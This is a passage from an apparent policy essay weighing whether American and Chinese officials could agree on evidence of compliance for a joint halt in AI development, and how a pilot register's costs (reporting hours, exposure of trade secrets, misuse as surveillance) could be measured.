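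American and Chinese officials could learn about p by discussing what evidence of compliance would make them willing to stop, without promising to stop. If no evidence would be enough for either side, monitoring built for a joint halt would be a poor investment. If both sides named tools that engineers could build within a few years, Vance's reason for doubt would be a reason to build them.

The cost is the easiest term to measure. A pilot register would show how many hours owners spend on reports, how often inspectors see trade secrets, and whether officials use the records for anything else. A pilot that leaked secrets or turned into general surveillance would strengthen the case for waiting, even if q proved high.
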